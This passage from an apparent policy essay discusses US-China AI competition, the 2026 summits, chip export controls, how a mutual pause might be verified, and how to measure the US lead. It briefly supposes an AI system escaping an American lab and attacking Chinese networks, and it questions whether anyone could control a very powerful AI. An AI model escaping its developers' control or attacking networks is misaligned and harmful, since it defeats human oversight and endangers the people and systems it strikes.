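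The effect on the US lead also depends on the kind of rule. A deployment lag lets companies sell a new model immediately but makes them wait to use it for their own research, so Chinese labs could start copying it during the wait. A compute cap would give companies more chips for serving customers, some of whom might be using fraudulent accounts. *America First* suggests that US companies could instead release new capabilities more slowly while still making progress internally. That might protect the lead, but the most dangerous research would continue at full speed where outsiders can't see it.

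### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By late 2026, the US and Chinese governments had started talking about AI safety but had not agreed to any slowdown. After a September summit in Washington, they announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's one-page statement gave few details. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi Jinping, who said that AI must develop under human control.

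Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some minimum safeguards but hadn't discussed what those would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific result, saying both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement restricts how armies use AI but doesn't require either country to develop it more slowly.

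EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation at the same meeting, while Xi called for joint work on AI's security risks. In public, Xi sounded more willing to cooperate than Trump did, although the claim that China would never cooperate usually comes from American opponents of pacing. However, Xi risked little by saying this, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in the leading country slowing down.

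An incident channel could still help. If an AI system escaped from an American lab and attacked Chinese networks, the US could quickly tell China that the attack wasn't deliberate. But neither country would learn from the channel how fast the other was developing AI.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Amodei supports both export controls and coordination with China. Controls give the US more room to slow down safely, and Anthropic thinks a large lead makes Beijing more willing to negotiate. But if the US restricts China's chips and then proposes a mutual slowdown, China could reasonably suspect that the US wants to keep it permanently in second place. *America First* notes that Chinese leaders have already spoken out against "new historical injustices" in AI.

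### What a two-country deal would have to verify

Anthropic has said that a credible pause would need several labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to confirm that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

Neither government is likely to give the other's inspectors the access that embedded evaluators have at Anthropic. A deal would therefore have to rely on what people can check from a distance, such as how many advanced chips each country has, where they are and whether large groups of them are training a model. Alexander mentions tags that let governments track a chip's location and use. These would help verify a treaty and make smuggling harder.

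Counting chips is difficult. Anthropic cites a case in which US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If a server with eight chips costs around $300,000, that would be about 67,000 chips. Anthropic also cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia, so inspectors would need access to data centers in countries that hadn't signed the deal.

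A simple limit would be easier to verify than most of the partial rules proposed for American companies. Inspectors might be able to confirm that a data center was switched off, but it would be much harder to confirm that it was using only 15% of its chips for capability research, because they would have to know what each job was for. An international deal might therefore have to be cruder than a domestic one, perhaps limiting the total number of chips in the largest clusters.

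### Which facts would settle the argument?

The disagreement about China is partly about measurable facts, such as the size of the American lead. Independent testers could give American and Chinese models the same secret questions every month and record how long Chinese models take to match each American result. This would cover only released models, so governments would need their own intelligence on unreleased ones.

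Researchers could also estimate how much Chinese labs depend on copying by comparing how long they take to match widely released US models and restricted ones. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations in April 2026. If Chinese labs consistently took much longer to match restricted models, that would suggest they rely on access to American models. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because companies tend to restrict their most advanced models, which are harder to match anyway.

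People would still disagree about how much a lead matters. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it has to lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model doesn't guarantee victory in a war against a country with more factories and engineers. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those advantages. People who think a three-month lead could decide who runs the world will accept almost no delay, while those who think neither country could yet control such a system have much less reason to want to build it first.
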